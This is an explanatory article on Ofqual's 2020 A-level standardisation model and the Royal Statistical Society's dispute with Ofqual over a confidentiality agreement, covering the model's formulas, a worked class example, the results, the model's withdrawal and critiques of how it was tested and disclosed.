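# The Royal Statistical Society and Ofqual's 2020 exam grading algorithm

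## How A-level grades were calculated in 2020

A levels are exams that students in England usually take at 18, most often in three subjects, and many university offers depend on the grades. No A-level exams were held in the summer of 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic kept most pupils out of school. Teachers proposed grades instead, and a statistical procedure designed by Ofqual, the exams regulator, then changed about four in ten of them, nearly always downwards. The procedure, which the public called "the algorithm", was dropped four days after students received their results.

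The regulator, Ofqual, is a government department without a minister at its head. It answers directly to Parliament and writes the rules for the exam boards, which set and mark the papers in a normal year. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS), the UK's learned society and professional body for statisticians, offered Ofqual expert help in spring 2020 but objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual required. After results day, the RSS asked for a review from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the arm of the UK Statistics Authority that regulates official statistics.

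### Why there were no exams, and what ministers wanted instead

The government's contingency plans covered ill students, flooded exam centres and leaked papers, but not the loss of a whole exam season. As late as 16 March 2020, Ofqual wanted to keep the published timetable and prepare some spare papers. Two days later ministers closed schools to all but vulnerable children and the children of critical workers, and officials saw little chance of holding exams that would require about a million students to travel to exam halls. In *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, which is the department's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Oldroyd (2025) could not establish exactly how ministers reached the decision. Surviving emails show that they reached it between 11.48 am and 2.35 pm on 18 March.

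On 31 March the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, sent Ofqual a formal direction, which it must by law take into account. He asked for every student to receive a calculated grade, based on their school's judgement and other evidence. He also asked Ofqual to standardise those judgements between schools and, as far as possible, to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years. This last request strongly influenced the model's design. Ministers feared grade inflation, a rise in the share of high grades without better performance, and expected teachers' estimates to cause it.

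Ofqual's staff had also warned, in a paper of 17 March that Ofqual later described to the inquiry, that people might accuse it of ignoring teachers and marking students down because of the previous year's results. They wrote that this "might be difficult to defend publicly".

In June, for each subject, each centre (a school or college that enters students for exams) submitted a centre assessment grade for every student, which was the grade it judged the student most likely to have achieved in the cancelled exam. It also submitted a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggested that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades.

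If the grades that centres submitted had stood, 13.9% of A-level grades would have been an A*, the top grade, compared with 7.7% in 2019, and 37.7% would have been an A or above, compared with 25.2%. Teachers told Ofqual's interviewers that they had generally based grades on how each student would perform on a good day. Centres also differed in how generous they were. Some that normally had results from A* down to E submitted no grade below an A.

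### The calculation

Ofqual called its standardisation model the direct centre performance model, and chose it from eleven models after testing them on data from earlier years. The exam boards ran it separately for each subject at each centre. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report published on results day, gives the fullest account and divides the process into nine steps.

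The exam boards first pooled each centre's grades in the subject from 2017 to 2019 and calculated the share of students who had reached each grade or higher.

Next they asked whether this year's group was stronger or weaker than its predecessors, using results in GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. A national table, the "prediction matrix", sorted past A-level students into ten bands by average GCSE score and gave the share of each band that had reached each grade in the subject. In Ofqual's illustration 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, and 6.7% of the fifth band. The boards applied this table to the centre's past students, then to its current ones, and added the difference between the two predictions to the centre's real past results:

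$$P_{kj} = c_{kj} + r_j\,(q_{kj} - p_{kj})$$

Here $k$ is a grade and $j$ is a centre. All the shares are cumulative, so the share for grade B includes students with an A or A*.

- $P_{kj}$ is the predicted share of this year's students at centre $j$ who reach grade $k$ or higher.
- $c_{kj}$ is the share who actually did so in the past years.
- $q_{kj}$ is the share that the national table predicts for this year's students, from their GCSE results.
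- $p_{kj}$ is the share that the same table predicts for the centre's past students.
- $r_j$ is the match rate: the proportion of students with usable GCSE records, worked out for the past years and for 2020, whichever is lower.

A centre whose students regularly do better than the national table predicts keeps its advantage, because $c$ comes from its own past results and the table affects only the adjustment. When few students have GCSE records, $r$ is small and the adjustment approaches zero. Ofqual gives the example of a centre with 35 students. In the past, 6.7% of its students earned an A*. The table predicts 6.5% for the current group and 5.2% for the earlier ones, and the match rate, $r$, is 0.89. The prediction is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9%, which is 2.8 students, so three get an A*.

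The exam boards then assigned grades from the top down by matching the centre's rank order of students to the predicted distribution. A student's own GCSE results counted only as part of the group's results. The grades teachers had proposed were used only where a centre had few entries in the subject.

The last step was a national check. The exam boards gave each student an artificial mark, on a scale with 100 marks to a grade, based on where the student's rank fell within the predicted grade band. They then set national grade boundaries so that results in each subject came close to a national prediction based on the GCSE results of that year's entrants. If a boundary was lowered, the students just below it were the first to move up a grade.

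### A class of 20

The following class is invented and simplified. Every student has a GCSE record, so $r$ is 1. The centre has entered many students in the past, and the national check does not change the grade boundaries. This year's group is slightly stronger than earlier ones, so the share of students given an A rises by five percentage points and the share given a C falls by the same amount.

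| Grade | Past share | Share after adjustment | Students given the grade | Teachers' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| A | 20% | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 6 | 6 |
| C | 25% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| D | 15% | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| E | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 |

The teachers' list has one more A* and one fewer E than the calculated list, with the same number of every other grade. Only one A* is available, so the student ranked second drops to an A and takes one of the five places there. The teachers had given As to the students ranked third to seventh. The As now go to the second to sixth, and the seventh gets a B without anyone having looked at that student's work. The same thing happens at each boundary below. The 13th student falls from B to C, the 17th from C to D, and the 20th from D to E. In total, five students each drop a grade because the teachers' list had one A* too many.

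How close did that student come? The artificial mark is

$$X = 100 \times \left(k + \frac{P_k - (\rho - 0.5)/n}{P_k - P_{k+1}}\right)$$

where $k$ is now the number of the provisional grade (1 for an E up to 6 for an A*), $\rho$ the student's rank, $n$ the size of the class, and $P_k$ and $P_{k+1}$ the predicted cumulative shares at that grade and the one above. For the seventh student, provisionally on a B, this gives 100 × (4 + (0.60 − 0.325) / (0.60 − 0.30)), or about 492. The provisional line for an A is 500, and the sixth student stands at 510. Had the national check moved the line down by ten marks, the seventh student would have had the A back, for reasons that had nothing to do with the school.

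### Small entries

A past distribution means little when it rests on a handful of people, so Ofqual let teachers' grades count where numbers were small. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the current entry and the entry in the past data:

$$\bar{n} = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{cur}}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{\text{hist}}}\right)^{-1}$$

Where this measure was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Where it was above 15, the boards used only the statistical prediction. In between, the boards blended the two distributions, giving the teachers' distribution a weight of $(15 - \bar{n})/10$, and then used the rank order to assign grades from the blend.

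The thresholds apply to the harmonic mean of the class size and the number of students in the past data, although they are often quoted as class sizes, which is only roughly right. A class of 8 with 24 students in the past data has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' distribution gets 30% of the weight. A class of 20 at a school with only two past entrants has a harmonic mean under 4, so all 20 students keep their teachers' grades.

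Because teachers' grades were generally generous, this rule raised results wherever small groups were common. Ofqual could have offset the effect by lowering larger groups' grades further, but decided this would be unfair to the students in them. The effect varied widely between subjects. In music, 68.9% of centres had few enough students to use teachers' grades alone, and the share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points from 2019. In mathematics, only 9.1% of centres had groups that small, and the share rose by 0.8 percentage points.

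### Results day

Students received their A-level results on 13 August 2020 (JCQ, 2020), and GCSE results followed a week later. In England, the share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points, a large change compared with an ordinary year.

Of 718,276 grades, 58.7% matched what teachers had proposed, 2.2% were higher and 39.1% were lower. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but 3.3% of all grades fell by two and 0.2% by three or more. Whittaker (2020) wrote in *A-level results 2020*, a report for the education newspaper Schools Week, that headteachers were already warning of volatile results for schools and individual students.

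Counting grades also understates how many people the model touched, since most students take several subjects. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), published that December, gives figures by student. Of 274,566 students, 184,406 had at least one grade lowered, which is 67%. (Ofqual's commentary swaps the figures for students with all and with none of their grades changed; the tables themselves agree with each other.)

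Much of the anger concerned private schools. Ofqual's results-day figures showed the share of grades at A or above rising by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges combined. The December figures cover a slightly different set of centres but allow a more detailed comparison. The last column below is calculated from Ofqual's counts of entries in small cohorts.

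| Type of centre | Rise in A and above since 2019 (points) | Teachers' grades lowered | Entries in small cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.4 | 33.8% | 8.3% |
| Secondary modern | 3.1 | 34.5% | 7.6% |
| Free school | 2.8 | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Comprehensive | 2.7 | 41.2% | 5.4% |
| Academy | 2.3 | 39.7% | 4.4% |
| Further education college | 1.5 | 45.6% | 5.9% |
| Selective state school | 1.3 | 39.1% | 1.9% |
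| Tertiary college | 1.1 | 34.7% | 0.9% |
| Sixth-form college | 0.2 | 39.8% | 0.6% |

The type of school was not an input to the model. Ofqual attributed the uneven rise in top grades mainly to small cohorts. The two ends of the table fit that explanation, because independent schools had many small groups and sixth-form colleges had hardly any. Cohort size explains the lowered grades less well. Tertiary colleges had almost no small groups but still had fewer grades lowered than most, while further education colleges had a fair number of small groups and had the most grades lowered. It also mattered how far teachers' grades exceeded their centre's past results, and officials noticed in July that further education colleges proposed the largest improvements on average. Independent schools gained from the small-entry rule, but a third of their teachers' grades were still lowered.

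### The withdrawal

The Scottish government cancelled exams on 19 March, a day after England, and Scotland's exams authority also adjusted teachers' estimates statistically. Scottish students received their results first, on 4 August. On 11 August, after a week of protest, Scottish ministers restored the teachers' estimates that the authority had lowered.

England's own results were due two days later. On 12 August Williamson promised that students could appeal based on a mock exam result. Ofqual published the conditions for such appeals on 15 August and suspended them within hours.

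On 17 August Ofqual announced that every student would receive the teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. In the invented class, all five students would get their teachers' grades back, including the seventh student, who would get the A. The decision also covered GCSEs, so the results that Ofqual's *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020* (2020) summarised on 20 August already used the higher grade. Wales and Northern Ireland also stopped basing results solely on calculated grades.

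After the change, 97.8% of final A-level grades matched the teachers' proposals. In the other 15,939 cases, the student kept the calculated grade because it was higher. The share of grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.4 points under the model.

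## The RSS's offer of help and the confidentiality agreement

Four months before results day, the RSS put forward two statisticians to help Ofqual with the model. Neither worked on it, and in August 2020 the two organisations argued in public about why. Much of the argument concerned a four-page confidentiality agreement, which Ofqual then published.

### The offer and the wait for an answer

Sharon Witherspoon, the RSS's vice-president for education and statistical literacy, wrote to Ofqual on 9 April 2020. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS alerts Ofqual to stats issues relating to 2020 exam grading* (2020), she also sent the letter to the Department for Education. She set out some statistical problems that any method would face and recommended an expert advisory group, which she thought "preferable to a purely internal process". Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*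 quotes the letter and names the two Fellows (RSS members) she suggested: Guy Nason, a professor of statistics at Imperial College who already sat on a Department for Education advisory group, and Paula Williamson, a professor of medical statistics at the University of Liverpool. The RSS had picked them partly because they had no ties to exam boards or their regulators.

Ofqual already had an advisory group, which first met in early April, but had not yet announced it. It replied to the RSS that it could consider the two Fellows only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Ofqual had not written the agreement with the RSS in mind, as it is dated 31 March, nine days before Witherspoon's letter, and has blanks for the signatory's name and organisation.

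On 13 May the RSS emailed its objections. It accepted that advisers should not give a running commentary, or reveal confidential information about schools or the models under test, but it objected to their having to stay silent for years afterwards about the choice of model. It also asked whether Ofqual would minute the discussions, and whether people could obtain the minutes through Freedom of Information requests. Minutes could show that an adviser had disagreed, even if the adviser was not free to say so. The RSS repeated its offer to help if the two sides could agree on more suitable terms.

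The advisory group was about to become more powerful. In board minutes from that same day, Ofqual (2020) recorded its board's support for leaving the final decisions on the model to Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's executive director for strategy, risk and research, and Mike Cresswell, the group's chair.

Having received no answer from Ofqual, the RSS submitted evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee on 8 June. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) told MPs that it had offered experts and wanted more transparency, but did not mention the agreement. An early draft had mentioned it, and the RSS later explained that it removed the passage to be constructive and to keep attention on larger issues. It also said that it had delayed the evidence in the hope of a reply. The footnotes are consistent with that delay, since they show that the RSS consulted web pages for the document on 13 May.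 The omission was courteous, but it meant that MPs could not learn from the evidence that the offer had stalled over a contract, at a time when they could still have asked Ofqual about it.

Ofqual replied on 3 July, 51 days after the RSS's email. By then schools had submitted their grades and rankings. Three weeks remained before 24 July, which Ofqual described to the Covid-19 Inquiry as the final date for adjustments. The Fellows were not involved during those weeks. On 6 August, a week before A-level results, the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS statement on grade adjustment in UK exams in 2020* (2020) noted that Ofqual had not taken up the offer.

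### The August letters

On 14 August, the day after A-level results, Witherspoon and the RSS's president, Deborah Ashby, wrote to the OSR asking for a review. In the letter, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) said that, as it understood the agreement, the terms would have barred the Fellows from publicly "commenting in any way" on Ofqual's choice of model for several years. It added that it had received no official response to its questions.

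Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, replied a week later that the RSS's account was incorrect on both points (Ofqual, 2020). He described the agreement as "a normal and entirely ethical mechanism" that let people speak freely and look at confidential data without fear that the details would leak while Ofqual was still deciding. He said signatories could make general comments about the process and discuss anything Ofqual had published. He also pointed to the reply of 3 July. He wrote that the RSS's letter had spread suspicion of Ofqual and called into question the reputations of the experts who did take part.

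There were good reasons for secrecy before results day. Taylor gave MPs two on 2 September (House of Commons Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). Publishing details of the model early could have influenced the grades teachers submitted, and publishing the full formula could have let some students work out their results before others. Advisers also had to discuss unpublished data on real schools. Ofqual had a further argument for keeping discussions private after August, since people may speak less freely if they expect a colleague to quote them once the work is over.

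Taylor also wrote that Ofqual was exploring how to give outside researchers access to the full data so that they could test other methods. Ofqual's *Data Sharing Advisory Committee Terms of Reference* (2021) shows that this became a formal project, whose aims included evaluating the 2020 grades. Researchers could use the data to test whether another model would have worked better, but not to find out who had argued for which model or why.

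Stian Westlake, the RSS's chief executive, answered Taylor on BBC radio. Civil Service World's *A-Level row* reports that he had shown the agreement to a lawyer, who called it "very widely drafted". Westlake's main objection was that Ofqual alone would decide what the advisers could talk about, because anything it chose not to publish would stay secret. When Ofqual asked the Fellows to sign, they could not know what it would later publish. He also said, according to the education magazine Tes, that the minutes were still not public and that the Fellows would still have been unable to join an open discussion if they had signed.

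On 24 August the Royal Statistical Society (2020) replied to Taylor in writing. It accepted that signatories could have commented on whatever Ofqual published, but argued that they could not have discussed the "choice of the model", including how Ofqual commissioned the work and settled the trade-offs.

### What a signatory could have said

Ofqual's *Non Disclosure Agreement* (2020) defines confidential information very broadly. Clause 1.1 covers "business, strategic, financial, technical, editorial, marketing or operational information of whatever kind" about Ofqual that Ofqual supplied for the project, whether or not it was sensitive or marked as confidential.

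Clause 1.2 then takes several things out of the definition:

- information that becomes public through no fault of the signatory
- information that the signatory gets from someone who is free to share it
- information that the signatory already knew independently
- information that the signatory develops independently of what Ofqual supplied
- information that a court or the law requires the signatory to disclose

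Clause 2.1(a) forbids the signatory to disclose the remaining information, or to use it for anything except the project, without Ofqual's written consent. Clause 4.1 also forbids any announcement or disclosure that the signatory is involved. Clause 6 keeps these restrictions in force for five years, until the end of March 2025.

Suppose one of the Fellows had signed and wanted to speak in late August 2020, after Ofqual published the formula. The table shows how the clauses would have applied to four things the Fellow might have wanted to do.

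| What the Fellow wants to do | Deciding clause | Allowed without Ofqual's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise the published formula | 1.2(a) | Yes |
| Say who set the unpublished limit on grade inflation, having learned it in a meeting | 1.1 and 2.1(a) | No |
| Publish an analysis that uses only public information | 1.2(d) | Yes |
| Reveal having advised Ofqual | 4.1 | No |

The first case supports Taylor. A signatory could have called the formula unfair, in print and under their own name, as soon as Ofqual released it. The RSS's first wording, "commenting in any way", was therefore broader than the text supports.

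In its second letter, the RSS used the limit on grade inflation as its example. The Education Secretary's direction had asked for grades similar to earlier years', but someone still had to decide how similar they should be. If a Fellow had learned in a meeting who decided this and how, the agreement would have barred them from disclosing it. Even here, the RSS slightly overstated the restriction by claiming that a signatory also could not have discussed whether the limit was appropriate. The agreement does not prevent a signatory from giving an opinion on that question if the opinion neither reveals nor uses confidential information.

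At the hearing on 2 September, the committee's chair suggested to Taylor that Ofqual had taken the decisions on the algorithm entirely by itself, and Taylor agreed. Minutes later he described the design, and the work on keeping standards steady, as "a process of continuous collaboration" with the Department for Education. Both answers may fairly describe different parts of the work, but they leave it unclear who set the limit on how much grades could rise. An adviser who had been present for the decisions might have been able to clear this up, but would have needed Ofqual's permission to do so in public.

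Independent analysis would have been harder to do safely than it appears. An adviser who had seen how the rival models performed would have found it difficult to show that a later paper did not draw on that knowledge. Clause 2.1(a) restricts the use of confidential information as well as its disclosure, so an adviser who chose which model to examine because of an unpublished result could arguably have breached it.

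The ban on revealing one's involvement mattered less for members of the advisory group, because Ofqual published their names. An expert who advised Ofqual privately would have had to keep their role secret. The ban also fits poorly with Taylor's assurance that members could make general comments about the process, because anyone Ofqual had not named would have had to make those comments without explaining how they knew about it.

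The RSS was therefore largely right on its narrower claim, which Taylor did not answer in his letter. He wrote that the agreement left people free to comment on "the model", but the sentence he was disputing, which he quoted in full, was about the choice of model. He also wrote that the agreement prevented only the disclosure of confidential information shared within the group. Under clause 1.1, that included unpublished reasons for choosing one model over another, which the RSS wanted its Fellows to be able to discuss. In fairness to Taylor, the RSS spelled out the distinction between the model and the choice of model only after he had written. Ofqual then declined to comment further.

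His reasons for secrecy are also much weaker for the years after results day. An agreement could have protected data on schools and students indefinitely while letting advisers discuss Ofqual's reasoning once students had their grades. In May the RSS had asked for more suitable terms, but there is no sign in either side's letters that Ofqual discussed any.

### Was the July email a response?

The RSS and Taylor disagreed about whether an email the RSS received on 3 July was an official response. The RSS wrote on 14 August that it "did not get an official response", while Taylor wrote that it had received one, "giving assurances about the purpose of this contract".

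The Royal Statistical Society quoted parts of Ofqual's email in its letter of 24 August. Ofqual had said it wanted the agreement "merely to enable us to speak freely and openly" and to share sensitive information, and had promised to be "fully transparent". According to the RSS, the email did not discuss the agreement's terms or the questions about minutes. Taylor's description is consistent with this, since he mentioned only assurances about the agreement's purpose.

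Ofqual did reply, but it seems to have left the main questions unanswered. On the radio, Westlake called the reply "a partial response", which is more accurate than the wording of the RSS's first letter. Most readers of that letter would have thought that Ofqual had never written back.

There is also evidence that the RSS let the conversation drop. In its statement to the inquiry, Ofqual described an email chain of 19 August 2020 in which Meadows and a colleague, Ian Stockford, recalled some early, well-meaning contact with the RSS and said that their workload had prevented follow-up conversations. They also recalled that Ofqual had contacted the RSS in July to discuss further engagement and heard nothing back. If they meant the email of 3 July, the RSS received an unsatisfactory answer and did not pursue it, with three weeks left to change the model. The RSS's letter of 24 August does not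 mention any reply.

Two days before Taylor publicly rebuked the RSS, Ofqual staff had explained internally that they had been too busy to follow up the society's offer of help.

### Were the Fellows ever candidates for the advisory group?

Press reports described the two Fellows as experts who would have joined the advisory group if they had signed the confidentiality agreement. The RSS's first letter gives the same impression, because a single paragraph discusses the shortage of independent members, the two Fellows and the agreement in turn.

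The correspondence is less clear. The RSS acknowledged on 24 August that in May it had been unsure whether Ofqual was considering the Fellows for the group, and had asked. The July email suggested that Ofqual had one-to-one conversations in mind instead. The agreement would have suited either arrangement, because its opening lines cover both written reviews and discussion at meetings. Taylor added to the uncertainty by defending the agreement only in terms of information shared "within the group".

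Ofqual does not offer either Fellow a seat in any of the letters. Most likely, it was open to occasional private advice and the RSS had hoped for more. The difference mattered because the group's chair shared the final say on the model, while someone who advised officials one-to-one would have had much less influence. Private advice would also have made the RSS's question about minutes more pressing, since one-to-one conversations can easily go unrecorded.

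### How independent was the group?

The RSS's other complaint was that too few of the group's members were independent. Meadows told MPs that only one of its ten members worked for an organisation associated with the exam boards (Cambridge Assessment). The others included independent consultants and people from Ofsted (the government's schools inspectorate), UCAS (the university admissions service) and the University of Oxford.

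The RSS used a different test in its letter of 14 August, counting as independent only people who were neither government employees nor current or former employees of the qualifications regulators. The member from Ofsted would fail that test, as would Tim Leunig, an economic adviser to the Chancellor, whom Ofqual identified to the inquiry as a member. Meadows's count and the RSS's complaint can therefore both be correct.

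Neither test works well for the group's chair, Cresswell. He sat on Ofqual's board, and Booth's *Ofqual disbands standards committee* describes him as a former chief executive of the exam board AQA. But in 2020 he was not employed by an exam board, and his seat on Ofqual's board did not make him an Ofqual employee. He was willing to oppose his colleagues on at least some matters. On 12 August he wrote to Taylor to dissent from the board's decision to accept appeals based on mock exams. Still, as a member of Ofqual's board, he was one of the people receiving advice from the group he chaired.

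Ofqual and ministers also answered that the RSS was already represented. Meadows told MPs that one member of the group also belonged to the RSS's education policy group. In the House of Lords on 23 September, a peer asked why Ofqual had not acted on the RSS's suggestion of a panel with independent statisticians. Hansard's *Education* (2020) records the minister, Baroness Berridge, replying that a member of the RSS had been on the expert group.

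Her reply shows that Ofqual had access to statistical expertise, which the RSS had not denied. In June the RSS had called the panel members it knew "serious and knowledgeable". But the RSS has around 10,000 members, and one who joins a panel does not speak for the society. If this member signed the same agreement, he would have needed Ofqual's written consent to tell his RSS colleagues what he heard there.

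## Whether the model was sound and its choices should have been public

Although neither Fellow worked on the model, the RSS raised statistical objections throughout the spring and summer of 2020. In June it told MPs that it did not think the system could be "proof against appeals", and suggested a review. On 6 August its Education Policy Advisory Group (EPAG) collected the objections in the *RSS EPAG Statement on Grade Adjustment in 2020 Examinations in the UK* (2020).

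The society accepted that teachers' grades needed some statistical adjustment. It also pointed out that exams are an imperfect measure, since markers differ and students have good and bad days, so critics should not hold calculated grades to a higher standard. But it objected that Ofqual had treated several uncertain things as fixed.

### What the RSS objected to

The RSS and Ofqual both expected teachers' grades to be too high on average, but they disagreed about the remedy. The RSS thought Ofqual should have asked schools for more information about each student, including coursework and mock exam results. Ofqual might then have been able to adjust grades individually rather than school by school.

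The model also treated each school's ranking as exact. The Royal Statistical Society objected that rankings are uncertain, especially in the middle of a class. Guy Nason, one of the two Fellows, had made the same point in evidence to MPs. In the invented class of 20, the sixth student gets an A and the seventh a B. If the teacher had ranked those two the other way round, they would have swapped grades and nobody else's grade would have changed.

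How sure could the teacher have been? Ofqual relied on research that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and students' real results, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. With correlations that high, teachers will rarely mistake a strong student for a weak one, but they may easily put neighbours in the wrong order. If results follow a bell curve, the chance that a teacher has two students the right way round is roughly

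$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $d$ is the gap between the two students on the teacher's scale, in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sixth and seventh of 20 students are typically about 0.14 standard deviations apart. With a correlation of 0.8, the teacher has them in the right order about 55% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. The figure is about 67% for the first and second students, and 84% for the third and tenth.

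Another objection was that the model kept each school's results too stable from year to year. Suppose each student in a class of 20 has an independent one-in-twenty chance of an A*. The class will then produce exactly one A* in about 38% of years, none in 36%, and two or more in 26%. The model awards one every year. Ofqual acknowledged in a June paper for its advisers that schools' results would vary less under the model than they do with exams. A class having an unusually good year could get credit only to the extent that its GCSE results had predicted the improvement.

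A student's own record counted for even less. Suppose nobody at a school has recently earned an A* in the subject, and this year's GCSE results add one percentage point to the predicted share of A*s. In a class of 20, that is a fifth of a student, so the top student gets an A at best, however good their GCSEs, unless the national check moves the boundary.

Ofqual had considered predicting each student's grade separately but rejected the idea. GCSE results correlate with A-level results at 0.57 to 0.71, which makes them a weaker guide than teachers' rankings, and Ofqual thought that letting them override the rankings would be close to profiling. This is a good reason not to rely on GCSEs alone, but the RSS had suggested using individual records to inform the adjustments where there was uncertainty. GCSE results would have been useful extra evidence for the sixth and seventh students, whose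 grades the ranking hardly settles.

The Royal Statistical Society also complained in its letter of 14 August that the model "privileged keeping within a percentage point or two" of earlier national results. This limit made the other problems harder to solve, because Ofqual could give few students the benefit of the doubt without raising national results.

### What looser rules would have cost

The RSS offered no formula of its own in August, but it admitted that giving more weight to individuals and to uncertainty might have meant "a somewhat larger uplift" in grades. To illustrate the size with the invented class, suppose the exam boards had moved up the student just below each grade boundary because the ranking could not reliably separate that student from the one above. This would have restored the five grades the model had lowered and raised the share of students with an A or above from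 30% to 35%.

Ofqual's own papers contained a more radical option, which was to start from teachers' grades and change them only where the statistics suggested that a school's grades were implausible. The advisers discussed this at their first meeting, in early April. Their views were mixed, but they leaned towards putting the statistics first. On 1 May someone in the group again suggested focusing on schools whose grades were out of line. In late June Taylor and Tim Leunig, the Chancellor's economic adviser, discussed asking schools to reconsider grades that were "wildly out of line", though they recognised that this was impractical.

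Ofqual's main argument against starting from teachers' grades was that generous schools would gain at the expense of careful ones. Schools that had raised their grades would keep the increase unless it looked implausible, while those that had kept their grades close to their past results would receive nothing extra.

There was strong evidence that teachers' grades were too generous. In 2011, before the pandemic gave teachers a reason to inflate their estimates, those at schools using the exam board AQA had estimated that 77.2% of their GCSE English students would get a C or better, and 65.2% did. On 9 July 2020 Ofqual's board heard that teachers' A-level grades were about 12 percentage points too high. At one private college, 73.8% of the proposed chemistry grades were an A*, compared with 34.2% over the previous three years. Querying only the unusual schools would also have been a large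 job, because data that Leunig sent to the other advisers showed that a third of schools had submitted grades averaging at least half a grade higher than in 2019.

Jon Coles, chief executive of the school group United Learning, proposed a different model in July and met the same argument. Meadows told the Department for Education that he was wrong to treat teachers' grades as reliable evidence that a school had improved. She argued that the grades mostly reflected how each school had gone about grading, and that his model would penalise schools that had used past results to restrain their grades.

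This argument is much weaker against giving students the benefit of the doubt over rankings. The exam boards could have applied such a rule to every school, scaled to class size, and a school would have gained nothing by proposing generous grades. The drawback is that grades would have risen nationally.

By law, Ofqual must aim to keep the standard behind each grade consistent over time, and the Education Secretary had asked for results similar to earlier years'. Neither requirement specified how much results could differ. A paper for the advisers' first meeting said that Ofqual might reasonably be lenient to protect students from an unreliable process, but that leniency would damage the credibility of the grades and disadvantage students in other years. It recommended a method that let Ofqual choose the level of leniency deliberately.

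Ofqual's 2025 statement to the Covid-19 Inquiry also helps to explain who set the limit, which was unclear from Taylor's answers to MPs. Ofqual's advisers generally wanted results in each subject to match previous years as closely as possible, partly for the sake of students due to take exams in 2021. On 4 May the board agreed to use statistical predictions to set the national results at every grade. By July the board had heard that decisions in students' favour would leave results 1% to 2% higher than usual. A minister therefore requested the tight limit, and Ofqual's advisers and board both supported it.

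### How Ofqual tested the model

Since there would be no 2020 exam results to compare with, Ofqual and the exam boards tested the candidate models on 2019. They used results from earlier years to predict each student's 2019 grade, then counted how often the prediction matched the student's actual grade.

Ofqual compared eleven approaches, mainly on four A levels (biology, French, drama and religious studies) and four GCSEs. Three were versions of the direct centre performance model. The other eight used regression, which estimates the relationship between students' earlier and later results and uses it to predict marks or grades. The direct models did consistently well. One regression model was about as accurate, but regression models were harder to run, and some failed to produce a solution. The exam boards had to process up to 157 qualifications in time for results day, so Ofqual had sound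 practical reasons for choosing a direct model.

However, all eleven approaches predicted a school's spread of grades from statistics and then used a ranking to assign those grades to students. The tests could show which method predicted the spread best, but not whether Ofqual should have started from teachers' grades or allowed for uncertainty in the rankings.

They also used the wrong rankings for judging how accurate the grades would be in 2020. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by their real exam marks instead. In its results-day report, Ofqual wrote that the "only limitation" of this substitution was that some students had tied marks. A much larger limitation was that teachers' rankings contain errors, while the exam order by definition contained none. Ofqual could have estimated the effect by randomly shuffling the 2019 order until it was only as accurate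 as teachers' rankings usually are.

The published accuracy figures are therefore mostly too high. In 51 of the 55 A levels tested, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students. This was true of only 12 of 22 GCSEs, which have a longer grade scale and for which Ofqual had fewer years of comparable data. In GCSE mathematics, English language and English literature, the model came within one grade for more than 99% of students. The A-level figures leave out schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject, where predictions were generally less accurate. However, the tests also left out the special rule for small groups, which may have made the model look less accurate in some cases than it would have been in practice.

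Being within one grade is also an easy standard to meet. If a student deserved a B, a grade of A, B or C counts as a success. Ofqual's review of the research found that teachers' past estimates of A-level grades had been exactly right 48% of the time and within one grade 92% of the time. Without standardisation, teachers' estimates had therefore been within one grade about as often as the model's grades were with a perfect ranking.

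The model's advantage over teachers' estimates was that its errors were less one-sided. Teachers overestimate about a third of grades and underestimate about a sixth, and some schools are much more generous than others. In GCSE English language, which Ofqual analysed in most detail, the model's errors for schools were spread evenly around zero and were only weakly related to students' sex, ethnicity or family income. The model was good at keeping national results steady and treating schools consistently. The tests are much weaker evidence that it graded individual students accurately, and universities used those individual grades.

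### What Ofqual told the public

Ofqual did consult on one of the biggest choices. From 15 to 29 April it asked whether the model should give more weight to teachers' grades or to statistics, explained the drawbacks of the first option, and said it preferred the second. Of the 12,623 responses, 89% supported the overall aims and 54% agreed that relying on schools' past results would be fairest. Schools and colleges were more favourable than students and parents.

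But the respondents were judging a principle, since Ofqual had not yet finished testing the models. Schools had not submitted any grades, so nobody could say how many would change. On 13 May Ofqual's board decided to consult the exam boards on the final details but "not consult publicly", as Tes' *How Ofqual decided to keep quiet on grading algorithm* (2020) reported when the minutes came out that October. At the same meeting the board moved transparency and simplicity to the bottom of its list of aims for the model, to avoid overstating the importance of simplicity compared with accuracy.

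By early July Ofqual had most of the data. Meadows told Taylor that 50% to 60% of calculated grades would match the teachers' grades. On 3 July staff proposed holding back the detailed specification until 20 August. Taylor later told MPs that some students could have used it to work out their results early. A few schools also hadn't finalised their grades and might have altered them.

On 21 July Ofqual published a general explanation of the model without the formulas. Sally Collier, its chief regulator, said that most students' grades would be the same as their teachers' and almost all would be within one grade. Her statement was true, but it concealed how many grades would fall and described agreement with teachers rather than accuracy. Ofqual released the specification on 13 August, with the A-level results.

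The RSS accepted that Ofqual could not publish a detailed algorithm before schools submitted their grades. But it argued that, once schools had done so, Ofqual could safely have described the alternative models, the evidence for each and the reasons for its choice. The Education Committee cited the society's June evidence when it called for more transparency, and the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, wrote in Tes in July that Ofqual should not be afraid of scrutiny.

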